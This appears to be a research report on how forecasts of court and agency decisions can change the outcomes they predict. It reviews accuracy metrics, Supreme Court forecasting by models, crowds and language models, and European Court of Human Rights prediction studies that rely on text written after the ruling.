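# When predictions of regulatory outcomes change the behaviour they predict

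## How a forecast can change the decision it forecasts

Statistical models and AI systems now forecast how courts and regulatory agencies will decide cases and applications. In an early attempt in the 1970s, two academics used a simple machine-learning method to predict the outcome of Canadian real estate tax disputes. *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity* (Alexander, 2023) reports that by 2023 the legal research companies LexisNexis, Westlaw and Bloomberg Law all offered some form of prediction tool. People buy these forecasts to act on them. A lawyer may turn down a client, a company may settle or rewrite an application, and an investor may sell. These actions can change the decision or remove the need for one, so anyone who later checks the forecast is comparing it with a result it helped to produce.

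Suppose an agency receives 100 applications and would refuse 40 and approve 60 if none of them changed. A model forecasts all these decisions correctly, and its operator warns the 40 applicants who face refusal. The agency then refuses the 15 who do nothing and approves the 25 who amend their applications. Because the model forecast 40 refusals and only 15 occurred, its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, even though every forecast was correct when the model made it and the warnings helped 25 applicants avoid refusal.

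If the operator had kept the forecasts private, the score would have stayed at 100%. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which may. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with enough authority would set off activity that invalidated it.

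### Three routes from a forecast to a decision

In the example, the forecasts affected decisions through the filings, because applicants learned what was coming and revised what they had submitted. Forecasts can also change which cases people bring or drop, and how the deciding body behaves.

Suppose that the 25 applicants withdraw instead of amending. The agency now decides 75 applications, refusing 15 and approving 60. The model is right about all 75, so its accuracy stays at 100%, but the refusal rate drops from 40% to 20%. An observer who saw only the decided cases might conclude that the agency had become more lenient, even though it had not changed how it treats applications. This is a selection effect, a change in which cases reach a decision rather than in how each case is decided. Lawyers who work for profit already consider risk when choosing cases, and Alexander sees prediction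 tools as a way for them to waste less money on losing ones. Lawyers' choices also affect the data the tools learn from. If a model finds that a certain lawyer's clients usually win, the reason may be that the lawyer turns weak cases away, in which case the finding would be of little use to a client with a weak case.

An applicant may repair a defect in a filing, say by adding a missing safety test, or may only reword it to resemble applications that succeeded before. The rewording is an instance of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a family that buys books because a model treats the number of books at home as a sign that a child will do well at school. The paper also points out that a forecast can make itself wrong even when nobody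 is gaming it, as when a navigation service sends so many drivers down the quickest road that the road clogs.

An official who sees a forecast may defer to it, resist it, or spend longer on the files it marks as doubtful. Suppose a model forecasts 50 refusals among 100 applications, and the agency would otherwise have refused only 40 of those 50, giving the model a score of 90%. If hurried officials treat the forecast as a reason to refuse, the agency refuses all 50 and the model scores 100%. Ten applicants are refused because of the model's errors, and those errors no longer lower its score. In *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, King and Mertens use the example of a teacher who is told that a pupil will succeed to distinguish two ways a forecast can fulfil itself. The teacher may set harder exercises, from which the pupil learns more, or may teach as before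 and mark the same work more generously. The harder exercises change the work being judged, as an applicant does by amending an application in response to a forecast, while the generous marking changes the judgment, as an official does by deferring to the forecast.

The routes can also reinforce one another. Alexander worries that a model will score a claim poorly because no one has won one like it before, and that lawyers will then drop it. Courts would get fewer chances to accept new kinds of claim, the next model would learn from records with even fewer such claims, and existing patterns of decision would become harder to change. Alexander calls this legal endogeneity and presents it as a risk that would remain even if the tools worked perfectly. This was a conjecture in 2023, and Alexander concedes in the same chapter that prediction was not yet transforming civil justice and that its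 effects were an open empirical question.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

Some forecasts are self-defeating, meaning they make the predicted outcome less likely, as the warning to the 40 applicants did. The forecast that the hurried officials deferred to was self-fulfilling because it made the predicted outcome more likely.

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". His paper *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) describes an imaginary bank that is sound until a rumour of insolvency leads its depositors to withdraw their money, which ruins it. By contrast, he noted, predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not affect its orbit. A footnote calls the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy a "suicidal prophecy" but does not discuss it further. Merton's definition is narrower than the one used here because it requires the belief to be false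 at the outset. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), by Michael Biggs, adds the condition that at least some of the people involved must not realise that their own belief helped to bring about the result. Neither condition suits forecasts of official decisions. A model may correctly predict that an application is more likely than not to fail and still make failure more likely, even when everyone involved knows it has that effect.

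*When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review by Fybish and Susnjak (2025), uses two medical examples throughout. A hospital model that marks a patient as likely to return soon after discharge may prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. A model that gives a patient a high chance of dying may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. If the hospital simply counted correct forecasts, the second model would look better, because its forecasts would come true and the first model's would fail. Merton had already noticed that a prophet whose forecast fulfils itself will cite what happened as proof of having been right all along. Unlike a self-defeating forecast, which leaves errors to investigate, a self-fulfilling one removes the evidence against it, so high accuracy cannot show that a forecast did not affect the outcome.

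A forecast can make the outcome it predicts both more and less likely. A public forecast that an agency will refuse a company's licence may lead the company to strengthen its application, but it may also scare off the investors who would have paid for the improvements. Which effect is stronger has to be established case by case. Neither occurs unless somebody believes the forecast enough to use it, and King and Mertens note that people often do so for reasons that have little to do with evidence, such as the forecaster's reputation, other people's reliance on the same figure, or an office procedure that requires a number when this one is available.

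This report covers forecasts of what a court or agency will decide. It therefore excludes well-known court software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, although Khosrowi and van Basshuysen argue in *Making a Murderer* that such an estimate can itself affect what the defendant later does.

### Performative prediction and the distribution map

A performative prediction changes the outcome or the data it is about once someone uses or publishes it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) dropped machine learning's long-standing assumption that a model does not affect the world that produces its data. Its opening example is a bank that estimates a high risk of default, charges the borrower a high interest rate for that reason, and so makes default more likely.

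To put this into mathematics they introduced the distribution map. Write θ for the parameters of a model, the numbers that fix what it predicts for each case. The distribution map is the rule that says which data people will see after they put that model to use, and D(θ) stands for those data: the mix of cases and outcomes that follows from using model θ. The fair way to score a model is then on the data it brings about:

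PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is a case together with its outcome, ℓ is the penalty for the model's error on that case, and E is the average over all cases. Perdomo and colleagues call the result the performative risk. Unusually, θ appears in the formula twice, once in the prediction and once in the data. In the example of the 100 applications, suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong forecast and 0 for a right one. The model's average penalty is 0 on the data from before the warning and 0.25 on D(θ), where 25 applicants have amended.

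The operator of a model usually does not know the map from models to data beforehand and can learn about it only by using a model and watching what happens. The map does not specify how a model changes the data, so the same notation covers withdrawn cases, reworded filings and deferential officials. In the basic version, the same model must produce the same data whenever someone deploys it, but past experience affects how courts and agencies behave. An applicant's lawyers may also ignore a forecasting tool in its first year and build their practice around it by its fifth. The basic formula cannot represent this change, though later extensions of the framework can.

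Data also change for reasons unrelated to any model. The usual term, concept drift, covers shifts from any source. Fybish and Susnjak separate drift from outside, such as the ageing of a hospital's patients, from drift that the model's own use sets off. For an agency, outside drift might come from a new statute that raises refusals from 40 in 100 to 55. If nobody had seen the forecasts, the statute would still have raised refusals, but the 25 applicants would not have amended. Falling accuracy looks much the same on a chart in both cases, and the usual response to both is to retrain the model on newer data. Telling them apart requires similar cases in which nobody saw a forecast, and few organisations that sell or use forecasts have had a reason to set any aside.

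### Reading an accuracy figure

Research on forecasting courts and agencies often uses four measures. One is accuracy, the share of forecasts that turn out right.

That figure means little without the base rate, which is how often the most common outcome occurs and therefore how accurate it would be to predict that outcome every time. Before the warning, the agency approved 60 of every 100 applications, so always predicting approval would have been 60% accurate, compared with 100% for the model. After the warning it approved 85 of every 100, so always predicting approval would have been 85% accurate, ten percentage points higher than the model.

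Many models give a probability instead of a yes or no, and they are well calibrated if those probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, a model that gives each of 20 applications a 70% chance of refusal is well calibrated at that level if the agency refuses 14 of them. Calibration alone is a weak test. A model that gave all 100 of the original applications a 40% chance of refusal would be perfectly calibrated, since the agency was going to refuse 40, but it would be useless to any single applicant. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecast that influences outcomes can also be perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the variation in them.

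The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of a 70% chance of refusal scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the agency refuses and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it approves. Unlike accuracy, the Brier score therefore penalises misplaced confidence. The model that gave 40% for every application would score 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time.

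All four measures use only the forecast and the outcome. None includes the decision the body would have made if no one had seen the forecast, so none can show by itself whether the forecast had any influence.

### Law as prediction

Lawyers were predicting court decisions long before anyone scored their predictions, and one famous account of law holds that law consists of such predictions. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., then a judge in Massachusetts and later a justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote that by the law he meant "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He asked readers to look at law as a "bad man" would, someone who cares nothing for morals but wants to avoid paying damages or going to jail. To such a person, a legal duty is only a prediction that certain conduct will bring certain penalties from a court. *The Descending Trail* (1997),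 a lecture on the essay, calls this Holmes's prediction theory of law. The theory already raises the problem discussed here, because Holmes thought that people pay lawyers partly for advice that will keep them out of court, and a client who takes that advice never finds out whether the prediction was correct. The theory also suits clients better than judges, because judges cannot settle a case by predicting their own ruling.

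### The order of the cases

The cases are ordered roughly from forecasts that barely affect the decision to forecasts that both the parties and the officials react to. The first is the US Supreme Court, which has been the subject of forecasts for twenty years. At the European Court of Human Rights, the main problem is leakage, which occurs when a test uses information that no real forecaster would have had. In drug approvals and civil lawsuits, forecasts begin to determine what reaches the decision-maker, and in patent applications and company reports they shape the text of the documents themselves. In bank supervision, both sides react, as banks model the supervisors' tests and supervisors watch forecasts about banks. The last cases are China, where courts have started using prediction themselves, and France, where the law restricts it.

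This report discusses two general questions after the cases. One is whether forecasts can settle into a stable state in which they stay correct after people react to them. The other is what a forecaster has an incentive to say when it can influence the result it is scored on. Cases where little depends on the forecast come first because they give the best available estimate of how predictable a court is under those conditions. Without that estimate, a high score in a case where everyone reacts to the forecast could mean either that the model anticipated the decision or that it helped cause it.

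## The US Supreme Court: twenty years of forecasts

The nine justices of the US Supreme Court choose about 60 cases a year from the thousands that losing parties ask them to review. They decide most of these by affirming or reversing the lower court's decision. The justices hold office for life and have little reason to care what anyone predicts. Each term opens in October and is named for that year, so the 2024 term ended in the summer of 2025.

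The justices reverse much more often than they affirm, mainly because they seldom take a case just to say that the lower court got it right. The petitioner, the party that asks for review, has historically won at least 66% of the time, according to Feldman's *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (2026). Stiglitz's *The Predictable Court* (2026) counts 41 reversals in 56 cases for the 2024 term, so anyone who predicted reversal every time would have been right in 73% of them.

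### From six variables to a crowd

Theodore Ruger and colleagues compared a simple decision-tree model's predictions for the 2002 term with those of legal experts. The model used six facts about each case: which appeals court it came from, its subject, the type of petitioner, the type of opposing party, whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the petitioner was making a constitutional claim. The experts were 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers, who predicted only cases in their own fields, before oral argument, the hearing at which the justices question both sides. Stiglitz reports that, in the group's 2004 paper, the model got about 75% of cases right and the experts 59%.

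The 59% is the average for experts predicting alone. When the researchers took the majority view of the experts on each case, accuracy rose to 66%, roughly what someone could achieve by predicting a win for the petitioner in every case of an ordinary term. The model and the experts predicted the votes of individual justices about equally well, with 67% to 68% accuracy.

Accuracy on votes can differ from accuracy on cases because a majority of the justices decides each case. In a 5–4 decision, a forecaster can get eight of the nine votes right and still name the wrong winner. In a unanimous reversal, a forecaster who expects a 5–4 reversal gets four votes wrong and the case right. Many studies report both figures, and the method that predicts votes more accurately may predict cases less accurately.

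Daniel Martin Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman (2017) extended the exercise to almost the whole history of the Court, covering some 28,000 cases decided between 1816 and 2015. They used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and trained it for each term only on earlier terms. The model correctly predicted 70.2% of case outcomes and 71.9% of votes, according to the abstract reproduced by Best Practice AI. Over the last century of the data, it beat a simple baseline rule by nearly 5%. That advantage is small, but sampling error over so many cases is too small to explain it.

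Some of it may also come from leakage. The model's inputs included information about when the Court issued its decision, which nobody has at the time of argument. A divided Court may take longer to decide, so the delay can help predict the result. When Stiglitz reran the model on the 2024 term, it got 75% of cases right with all its inputs and 73% with only those known at argument, no better than always predicting reversal. A slightly adapted version of Ruger's model got 72%.

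Human forecasters have done better in recent years. In 2009, Blackman founded FantasySCOTUS, a free online league for predicting the Court's decisions. In *Justice Alito* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, Blackman recalls that the best players predicted up to 85% of cases correctly, while the algorithm Blackman built with colleagues peaked at about 70%. The league's players together got 81% of cases right in the 2021 term and 75% in the 2022 term (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Congratulations to Brady Kelly, the Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS OT 2022*), then 83% in the 2023 term and 76% in the 2024 term (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024*, 2025). Each term has only about 55 cases, so a crowd with a constant 79% chance of getting each case right would produce swings of this size by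 luck alone.

The players also have an advantage over Ruger's experts, who had to make their predictions before oral argument. FantasySCOTUS accepts predictions until the Court releases its decision, so players can listen to the argument, read commentary on it and see how long the Court is taking to decide.

### A language model trained on the justices

Stiglitz used a language model to try to forecast more accurately than the crowd. Stiglitz started with Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, before the 2024 term began, and trained it further on about 1,000 decisions and 9,000 votes from the 2010 to 2023 terms. For each case, other language models turned the lower court's decision, the briefs and the argument transcript into a structured summary. The trained model used that summary to estimate the probability that each justice would vote to reverse.

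A forecast for the whole case then requires an assumption about how strongly the justices' votes are correlated. If each of the nine has a 60% chance of voting to reverse, the chance of a majority for reversal is 73% if they vote independently and 60% if they always vote as a bloc. Stiglitz estimated the degree of dependence from earlier data, simulated each case 10,000 times, and used the share of simulations that ended in reversal as the forecast.

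The model got 82% of the 2024 term's cases right, more than the crowd, and 74% of the votes, fewer than the crowd.

| Forecaster | Period | Cases right | Votes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict reversal | 2024 term | 73% | 65% |
| Ruger's experts, individually | 2002 term | 59% | 68% |
| Ruger's model | 2002 term | 75% | 67% |
| Ruger's model, rerun by Stiglitz | 2024 term | 72% | 68% |
| Katz's model | 1816–2015 | 70% | 72% |
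| Katz's model, rerun with inputs known at argument | 2024 term | 73% | 68% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 2024 term | 76% | about 80% |
| Stiglitz's model | 2024 term | 82% | 74% |

The two-century figures are not directly comparable with the 2024 term's base rate, because for much of those two centuries the Court had little choice over which appeals it heard, and it affirmed more often.

One term is also very little evidence. The standard error of 82% on 56 cases is about five percentage points, so a model with a long-run accuracy anywhere from 72% to 92% could plausibly have produced this result. That range includes the base rate of 73%. The precision and recall that Stiglitz reports imply that the model departed from the rule of always predicting reversal in only nine cases. It forecast affirmance in those nine and was right in seven, so its whole advantage over the rule is seven cases gained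 and two lost. Someone who tossed a coin for those nine cases would do at least as well about 9% of the time. The model's lead over the crowd is smaller still, at about four cases. Stiglitz urges caution about the sample size and has been posting live predictions for the 2025 term to test the model further. Halving the standard error would take four terms, by which time new justices may have joined and the mix of cases may have changed.

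The probabilities give somewhat better evidence of skill. Across individual votes, the model's Brier score was 0.17. Stiglitz compares this with 0.35 for predicting reversal with certainty every time, which is an easy standard to beat. Giving every vote a 65% chance of reversal would score about 0.23, still clearly worse than the model. The model was also right in every case where it gave its prediction a probability of at least 75%. If that held over more cases, it would mean those probabilities were too low.

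### Oral argument and the June cases

To find out how much of this accuracy came from oral argument, Stiglitz trained a second model on the same material without the transcripts. It predicted 70% of votes and 71% of cases correctly, and its accuracy on cases was slightly below the base rate. Without the transcripts, the model mostly predicted reversal and identified only three of the 15 affirmances, compared with seven for the full model.

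Justices' questions at oral argument help predict how they will vote. In an article written shortly after he joined the Court, Chief Justice John Roberts studied 28 cases and found that the side asked more questions lost 86% of the time. Stiglitz found that adding argument transcripts to a model raised its accuracy by ten points or more for Justices Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch, but by almost nothing for Justices Alito, Thomas, Barrett and Kavanaugh. Without transcripts, the model was right only about 55% of the time for Gorsuch, which suggests that its other inputs are poor predictors of his votes. It already predicted Sotomayor's and Jackson's votes about as well as those of most of their colleagues, so the gain for them is more likely because they ask unusually frank questions.

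None of this shows whether oral argument changes votes. A justice who decided while reading the briefs may ask hostile questions of the side that is going to lose, and a model can predict the vote from those questions even if the answers don't change it.

Stiglitz's model got 90% of the June decisions right, against 67% of those from March to May, even though the Court tends to release its most contested decisions in June, at the end of the term. Many contested cases divide the six justices appointed by Republican presidents from the three appointed by Democrats, and a model trained on past votes can easily learn that division. The model correctly predicted eight of the nine 6–3 decisions, but only six of the ten 7–2 decisions and one of the six cases in which the justices unanimously affirmed.

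An important, bitterly disputed case can therefore be easier to predict than a technical dispute over the wording of a statute. In *Thompson v. United States*, about a man convicted of making false statements to a bank regulator, the model predicted that Alito and Thomas would uphold the conviction, in line with their usual scepticism towards criminal defendants. Both voted to reverse, because the statute covers false statements but not merely misleading ones. With so few cases in each group, the June pattern could be specific to one term. It also helps a forecaster less than the 90% suggests, because nobody knows for certain when a case is argued whether the decision will come in June.

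### General-purpose language models

Building Stiglitz's model required years of court records. Lawyers can now upload a case's briefs to a commercial chatbot and ask who will win. Blackman writes on The Volokh Conspiracy that AI has "completely obliterated" the older work, and that an AI agent will be far more accurate than an algorithm that needed hours of preparation for each case.

Amit Haim and colleagues (2026) tested several such models using only prompts, with no further training. According to Stiglitz, the models got between 76% and 82% of cases right on the 2023 term, a little below the crowd's 83%. Because the Court decided those cases by the summer of 2024, newer models' training data may include the results, a problem discussed in the next section.

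In *Predicting the Court* (2026), Hayley Stillwell and Sean Harrington evaluated GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the 2025 term. This was also a small set, since the Court accepted 59 cases for argument and dismissed one of them (Ballotpedia, *Robe & Gavel*, 2026). The models did surprisingly well on some aspects of the decisions, but Stillwell and Harrington concluded that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the accuracy in predicting individual justices' votes came from the Court's ordinary ideological alignment. The models also predicted too many ideologically divided decisions, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court resolved on narrow, often technical grounds.

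Suppose a model forecasts that the six conservative justices will vote to reverse and the three liberals will dissent, and the Court then reverses unanimously on a point of procedure. The model predicts the outcome correctly, along with six of the nine votes (67%). But its forecast implied an ideological dispute, so a lawyer who relied on it would have prepared for the wrong argument. Across a term, a fixed rule that puts each justice in their usual camp can score respectably without using any information from the briefs. A fair test would compare each model with that rule and with always predicting reversal.

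An informal experiment on the previous term found the same tendency. *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court*, published by Next Big Idea Club, describes giving a popular AI model the briefs in each case of the 2024 term. The model forecast unanimous decisions in 21% of cases and 6–3 splits in 42%. In fact, 42% were unanimous, and Stiglitz's figures show only nine 6–3 decisions by the full Court. The article concludes that language models are "notoriously bad" at predicting the Court. That is a fair description of this model's forecasts of how the justices would divide, but it is too strong for predicting who wins, where Haim's best model came close to the crowd.

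In *Chatrie v. United States*, police investigating a bank robbery had obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to hand over location data for phones near the bank. A federal trial court allowed the evidence, and 14 of 15 appeals judges voted to affirm. After the Supreme Court heard argument, National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) reported a test of three commercial legal tools, CoCounsel, Harvey and Lexis Protégé, which each received the same case documents and prompt. All three predicted reversal, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2. The results appeared on June 17, before the ruling, so the predictions could not have drawn on it.

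The Court later held 6–3 that obtaining the records was a search under the Fourth Amendment, as Feldman reports. The tools had expected a majority to object to the way police got the data, so they got that central question right, though none predicted the exact vote. They also did better than the Associated Press, which had reported after the argument that the justices seemed inclined to let police use such warrants. But anyone who followed the base rate would also have predicted reversal. A court also need not exclude evidence just because police carried out a search to get it, and several of the lower-court judges would have admitted this evidence because the officer had relied on the warrant in good faith. The test covered only one case, with one run per tool, and the three answers are not independent because the tools worked from the same documents.

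### Do the forecasts influence the justices?

The justices could easily see forecasts if they wanted to. *The Economist* publishes predictions from SCOTUSbot, which models each justice on their votes, speeches and writings, according to *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump*. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open invited the public to compete with language models on cases from the 2025 term in its *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge*. Reporters used to ask Blackman whether the justices looked at FantasySCOTUS. He would joke that Justice Kennedy might check the league to see which way to vote, but he had no way of knowing whether any of them looked.

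The justices know that the technology exists. In March 2026 Justice Alito asked Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer who had used Claude to simulate a Supreme Court argument, whether the Court should ask Claude to decide the case before it, and the courtroom laughed. Two weeks earlier, Roberts had said in a talk at Rice University that it might take "a great deal of courage" for a judge to go against a confident algorithmic prediction. Stiglitz treats this as a risk of over-reliance. Roberts was expressing a worry about judges in general and gave no example of this happening.

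The Court's procedure limits the chance for forecasts to influence the justices. They normally take a first vote in private within days of oral argument, and then spend weeks or months writing opinions. Forecasts that rely on the argument, including the most accurate ones, mostly come after that vote. The *Chatrie* predictions, for example, appeared less than a month before the term ended. Forecasts made after the vote could affect the decision only if a justice was thinking of switching.

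The accuracy record also shows no sign of influence. If justices had begun to follow public forecasts, the crowd's accuracy should have risen, but it fluctuated between 75% and 83% over four terms. This is weak evidence, because a small effect would be invisible in so few cases, and a rise could have had other causes, such as the new appointments that Blackman thinks have made the Court more predictable. A direct test would be to publish forecasts for a random half of a term's cases and withhold the rest. With about 29 cases in each half, a one-term test could reliably detect only a very large effect, of about 20 percentage points or more.

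Lawyers have more reason to react. Unikowsky's simulation is one way to prepare, and Blackman believes many lawyers now use AI to generate likely questions, though they may not admit it. A lawyer who learns from a forecast which justice's vote is in doubt can aim the argument at that justice, which could change the result. Forecasts can also affect which cases reach the Court. Stiglitz points out that a model trained on past decisions would probably have predicted defeat in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case that ended legal segregation in public schools. Even Thurgood Marshall, who argued it, had doubted that the justices were ready. The parties went ahead anyway, so the example shows what could be lost if litigants deferred to such forecasts, but it is not evidence that they do.

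### The tariff case

*Learning Resources v. Trump* is the best-documented recent example of people acting before a Supreme Court decision. The Court had to decide whether the International Emergency Economic Powers Act allowed the president to impose sweeping tariffs. Importers had paid billions of dollars in duties and stood to recover them if the Court ruled that it did not. In February 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 against the tariffs (Bomboy, 2026, *The Supreme Court in Review*).

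A public forecast was available throughout. Traders staked more than $10 million on the case on Polymarket and Kalshi, prediction markets where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract's price can be read as the probability of that event. From September 2025 until the end of October, Polymarket's price implied a 40% to 50% chance that the government would win, and neither side's brief moved it much. The price implied a chance of about 40% on the morning of the argument, November 5, fell as low as 18% while the government's lawyer was still speaking, and settled at around 25%. In early 2026 it climbed to the mid-30s before falling back.

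During the same months, many importers sued to protect their right to a refund, including the retailer Costco, which filed in the Court of International Trade in late November. Some importers sold their refund claims to investors for a fraction of what they had paid in duties. These actions may be connected with the fall in the government's odds, but the timing alone does not establish that.

The lawsuits, however, made sense at almost any odds. Suppose a company has paid $10 million in duties and a protective suit costs $50,000. The suit is worth bringing if it raises the chance of a full refund by more than half a percentage point. Whether the government has a 40% or a 25% chance of winning hardly matters to that decision. The companies were reacting to an uncertain outcome and a close deadline. Customs officials were due to start finalising Costco's duty bills in mid-December, and Costco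 feared that it would then lose its refund. The companies would have had good reason to sue even if nobody had published a forecast.

The sale of a claim is different because its price depends on the probability of winning, so a forecast could change what people do. If the importers' chance rises from 60% to 75%, a claim that pays only if they win becomes worth a quarter more, other things being equal. But the buyers and sellers had heard the same oral argument as the traders on Polymarket, so a change in claim prices after November 5 could reflect the argument itself. Showing that the forecast had its own effect would require evidence that claim prices followed the market odds when there was no news about the case, or records of a buyer or seller relying on those odds. Even then, the forecast would have influenced the sale of claims, and so who received the refund, without changing the ruling.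 It would therefore not have been performative with respect to the decision it predicted.

A forecast could also have affected the ruling more directly, through the importers' lawyers. Neal Katyal, who argued against the tariffs, has described using the Harvey software to prepare. A post on LexBlog takes one of his remarks to mean that Harvey predicted Roberts would agree with the challengers' main theory. Roberts did agree, and he wrote the majority opinion. If the prediction led Katyal to put more weight on that theory, it might have helped to persuade Roberts. But the same post notes that Roberts's opinion closely followed an earlier one by Judge Contreras, who had heard the case in a lower court. That opinion was public, so Harvey could have drawn on it, Katyal could have read it without any software, and Roberts could have found it persuasive whatever Katyal emphasised.

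## The European Court of Human Rights: predicting a ruling from text written after it

Researchers studying the European Court of Human Rights have mostly worked from the rulings themselves, while most Supreme Court forecasters work from material that exists before the ruling, such as briefs and oral argument. The Court, in Strasbourg, hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. It publishes its judgments online in a standard layout that a program can easily split into sections. This makes it easy to build a prediction model, but also easy to test the model on text that isn't available until the Court has decided.

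### What the 79% measured

Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, used 584 decided cases about torture and inhuman treatment, the right to a fair trial, or the right to private and family life. They chose equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so always giving the same answer would have been 50% accurate.

The researchers removed the section that announces the outcome and counted how often common words and short phrases appeared in the rest. They also grouped phrases that tended to occur together into 30 topics. They then used a support vector machine, a type of classifier, to learn which phrases and topics were typical of violations. In this study, it gave each phrase or topic a positive or negative weight and added up the weights. They trained it on nine-tenths of the cases, tested it on the remaining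 tenth, and repeated this until they had tested every case.

The best version of the model used the topics together with the judgment's account of the events behind the complaint, and it got 79% of cases right. The model got 76% right using only the account of events, and 62% using only the section on legal arguments. Aletras and colleagues took this as some support for legal realism, the view that judges respond more to the facts of a case than to legal rules. But 360 of the 584 cases had no section on legal arguments, so the low score for that section is weak evidence about how much the law matters.

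News reports presented the result as forecasting. *AI predicts outcomes of human rights trials* (2016) announced that an AI method had predicted the Court's decisions with 79% accuracy. Legal Futures' *The robot judge* called this similar to the 75% that Ruger's model had achieved on the US Supreme Court. Ruger's model, however, used only facts known before oral argument.

The Strasbourg model was not limited to information available before the ruling, because the account of events it used is part of the judgment. Suppose a prisoner complains about an overcrowded cell, bad food and a delayed letter. If the Court finds a violation because of the overcrowding, it may describe the cell in detail in its judgment and give the letter one line. A model can learn to associate detailed descriptions of cells with violations. The prisoner's lawyer has only the original complaint and doesn't know which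 point the Court will describe in detail.

Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that the Court might describe the facts to fit its preferred outcome. They used judgments because they had no access to the applications and briefs, and they gave reasons to think the problem was limited. The Court usually relies on national courts for the facts, it has to appear neutral, and the parties seldom dispute its account. These arguments are reasonable, but testing them would require a comparison with documents written before the ruling.

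*Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2023), by Masha Medvedeva and colleagues, separates three tasks that researchers had all been calling prediction. Outcome identification means finding the verdict in a text that states it. Outcome-based categorisation means sorting past judgments by result after removing the verdict, as Aletras's model did. Only outcome forecasting concerns a decision the court has yet to make. In machine learning, "prediction" can mean assigning a label to any item outside the model's training data, even if the answer has been public for years.

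### The same cases before and after the ruling

The Court also publishes some documents before it rules. When it wants a government to respond to a complaint, it sends the government a summary of the applicant's account and some questions. It does this for roughly 15% to 20% of applications, often years before the judgment.

In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (2021), Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues matched these summaries with the final judgments in the same cases. They trained one set of models on the summaries and another on the facts sections of the judgments, always training on earlier years and testing on a later one. One model was a word-based classifier like Aletras's. Another, H-BERT, was a neural network that takes account of each word's context.

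| Year of ruling | Always predict a violation | Word-based model, early summary | Word-based model, judgment | H-BERT, early summary | H-BERT, judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 60% | 68% | 78% | 68% | 84% |
| 2019 | 58% | 67% | 79% | 65% | 92% |
| 2020 | 67% | 65% | 62% | 62% | 56% |

For the 2019 rulings, H-BERT's accuracy was 92% with text from the judgments and 65% with text written before them. An applicant who had seen only the 92% figure might turn down a settlement because of a forecast based on the earlier text, which was only seven percentage points more accurate than always predicting a violation. H-BERT also beat the simpler model by a wide margin on the judgments in 2018 and 2019, but never on the early summaries.

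In 2020 the models did worse on the judgments than on the summaries, and all of them did worse than always predicting a violation. Medvedeva and colleagues checked the length of the cases, their vocabulary and the countries involved, but found no explanation. The comparison with the base rate is slightly unfair to the models, because the researchers trained them on equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so they could not learn that violations were more common.

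The judgments' facts sections were a little longer than the summaries, but shortening them did not reduce the word-based model's score. The researchers concluded that the ruling affects how the Court words the facts. Part of the gap probably has another cause, since the early summary contains only the applicant's side and the Court later hears from the government. Some of what the judgment adds is new evidence, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of hindsight. The distinction matters for understanding how judges write, but a forecaster working at the time of the summary has neither the later evidence nor the wording influenced by the ruling.

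The passage of time also makes forecasting harder. An earlier experiment on the three rights that Aletras studied reached 77% accuracy when it mixed cases from all years, but averaged 58% to 68% when it trained on older cases and tested on newer ones. Both versions used text from the judgments. One reason may be that the disputes change. For example, the right to private life covers correspondence, which forty years ago mostly meant letters.

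*JURI SAYS* (Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a public website that predicts rulings from the early summaries. Each month the site trains a new model without that month's cases, predicts their outcomes, and shows the predictions beside the actual rulings. The paper reports 75% accuracy for the site, while the 2021 study by Medvedeva and colleagues reports around 70%. The summaries are written before the rulings, but the site makes its predictions after collecting the month's rulings, too late to influence those cases.

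A lawyer could still use the same method on a pending case. COHUBICOL, a Brussels-based research project on computational law, warns that any such prediction rests on a one-sided summary and might lead lawyers to base their strategy on something other than the legal merits.

### How many studies forecast anything

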